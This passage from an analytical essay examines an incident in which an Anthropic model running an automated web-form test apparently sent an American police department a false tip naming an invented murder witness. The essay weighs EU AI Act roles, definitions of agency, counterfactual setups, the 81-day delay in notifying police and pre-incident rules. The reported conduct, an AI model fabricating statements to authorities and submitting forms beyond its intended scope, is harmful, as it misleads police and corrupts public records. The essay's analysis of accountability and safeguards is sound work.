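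The EU roles are hypothetical because the website and the police were American. If a similar test had reached a European police force, Anthropic would be the provider of the model and probably both provider and deployer of the test system. The AI Act exempts testing before a product's release but not testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute which applies to a test of a model already on sale. The system would probably not be high-risk, because its purpose was not on the list of sensitive uses. The European Commission advises that agents disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. Following this advice would have addressed the problem well, since a tip marked as an Anthropic test would have misled nobody. But the disclosure duty behind the advice took effect on 2 August, fifteen days after the tip.

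### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose an Anthropic employee had to approve each submission and approved this one. The system would drop from level 5 to level 4 on the user-role scale, and its impact would be less direct. Her approval would also settle the question of authority, because Anthropic could no longer argue that the model had gone beyond its instructions. The other results would hardly change. The model would still run in a loop with a tool for submitting forms, and would still be a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which does not depend on whether a person approves the action. The tip would still need a label under the EU rules.

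Whether her approval protected the police would depend largely on what she saw. She would probably have withheld it if the screen had shown the whole tip under the police department's name, but she might have clicked through a box that read only "Submit form 212?" She could also take much of the blame, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assign more responsibility to a human whose teammate is an AI.

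The verdicts change most if a chatbot drafts the tip and a person pastes it into the form. The system is no longer an agent under the architectural definition, because it has no tools. It ranks near the bottom of the agency scales and is only a simple processor in Mitchell and colleagues' table. The person becomes the one who acted, so a lawyer or sociologist would start with her. The EU's disclosure duty would mainly protect her as the chatbot's user, and she already knows she is using one. The police would still receive the same words, so the falsehood in their records changes least of the harms in the table, which is an advantage of starting from values. The falsehood's likelihood does change, because a person would have to choose to deceive the police, and nobody at Anthropic made that choice.

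If a customer, rather than Anthropic, runs the system, the answers about agency stay the same but responsibility becomes much harder to assign. Suppose a web design company builds a loop around Haiku 4.5 to test forms on its clients' websites, and a link leads the model to the police page. The company is the principal. Under the EU roles it would be the provider and deployer of the agent, while Anthropic would have duties only for the model. The company could fairly blame the model for inventing a witness, and Anthropic could fairly blame the company for letting the model leave its clients' websites.

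The police would also be less likely to find out. Anthropic discovered the tip by reviewing its own transcripts, but a small company might not keep any or might delete them after a month. Cutting off internet access for Anthropic's internal evaluations would not affect the customer either.

Finally, several agents could share the work, with one picking the pages, another inventing the tasks, a third filling in the forms and a fourth checking the result against the rules. The system would count as "agentic AI" under the OECD's usage, but its EU classification would probably not change, as with the tax software. Anthropic would still be the principal, but an investigator would have to trace which agent passed on which instruction.

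Dividing the task among agents could make the accident more likely. The agent that fills in forms might receive only the field names and a request for plausible text, without learning that the page concerns a murder. An instruction to avoid anything destructive would then help it little. For the engineers, the main question is still which agent can submit forms, and removing that permission from one agent could prevent all four from submitting a form to the police.

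### Starting from the harm instead

A sceptic could argue that the word "agent" contributed little to this comparison. Anthropic appears in the last column of nearly every row, and the police could complain about the tip without deciding whether Claude was an agent. An investigator could start with the false statement in the police records and work backwards. The statement got there because the website accepted the form. The model could submit the form because Anthropic had connected it to live websites, had not excluded forms and had let the test choose pages at random. From each of these facts, the investigator could identify a possible precaution and someone who could have taken it.

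This method also brings out the delay in telling the police, which all six kinds of definition tend to miss because it had nothing to do with whether the system was an agent. The police objected to the delay as well as to the tip. They learned of the tip after 81 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another nine to report it. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but Novaknown objects that Anthropic already knew enough on 28 September to stop the test. A brief warning that day would have taken very little effort. Someone working backwards would ask about those nine days even if a chatbot or an ordinary script had sent the tip.

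After an incident, then, the sceptic is largely right. An investigator can establish the cause and find the people who could have prevented the incident, and arguing over terminology may only delay her. If the law treats "agents" differently, she will have to decide whether the system counts as one, but she can do that once she knows what happened.

Working backwards is much less useful before anything has gone wrong. Few people planning a test on random web pages would have listed an invented murder witness among the possible harms. Testing every program for such surprises is also impractical. Rijo notes that Anthropic's report does not give the share of runs in which these behaviours appeared. If a model sent a false tip once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A company with hundreds of programs therefore needs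 some description of them to decide which to test for longer.

A register raises the same difficulty. Philadelphia might want to know about automated systems that could write to its public forms. Companies cannot register accidents that have not happened, but the city could ask them to register any system that can submit forms on websites its operator does not own. This wording avoids the term "agent", as Schuett recommends, but it is still a definition and can still be too broad or too narrow. It would cover a simple script that enters a postcode on other companies' websites to compare prices, and it would miss the chatbot whose user pastes the tip into the form.

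Restrictions also have to be in place before an incident to prevent it. Blocking form submissions would have stopped this tip, but applying the block to every program would also disable the agent that returns a pair of shoes. A developer has to choose which systems to restrict, and on which websites, without knowing which will misbehave.

Even an investigation depends on earlier decisions about what to record. Anthropic could trace the tip because it had kept the transcripts of a test it considered low-risk, and the police did not know a machine had written to them until Anthropic told them. Lawmakers who want such records of the next incident have to require them beforehand and specify which systems the requirement covers.
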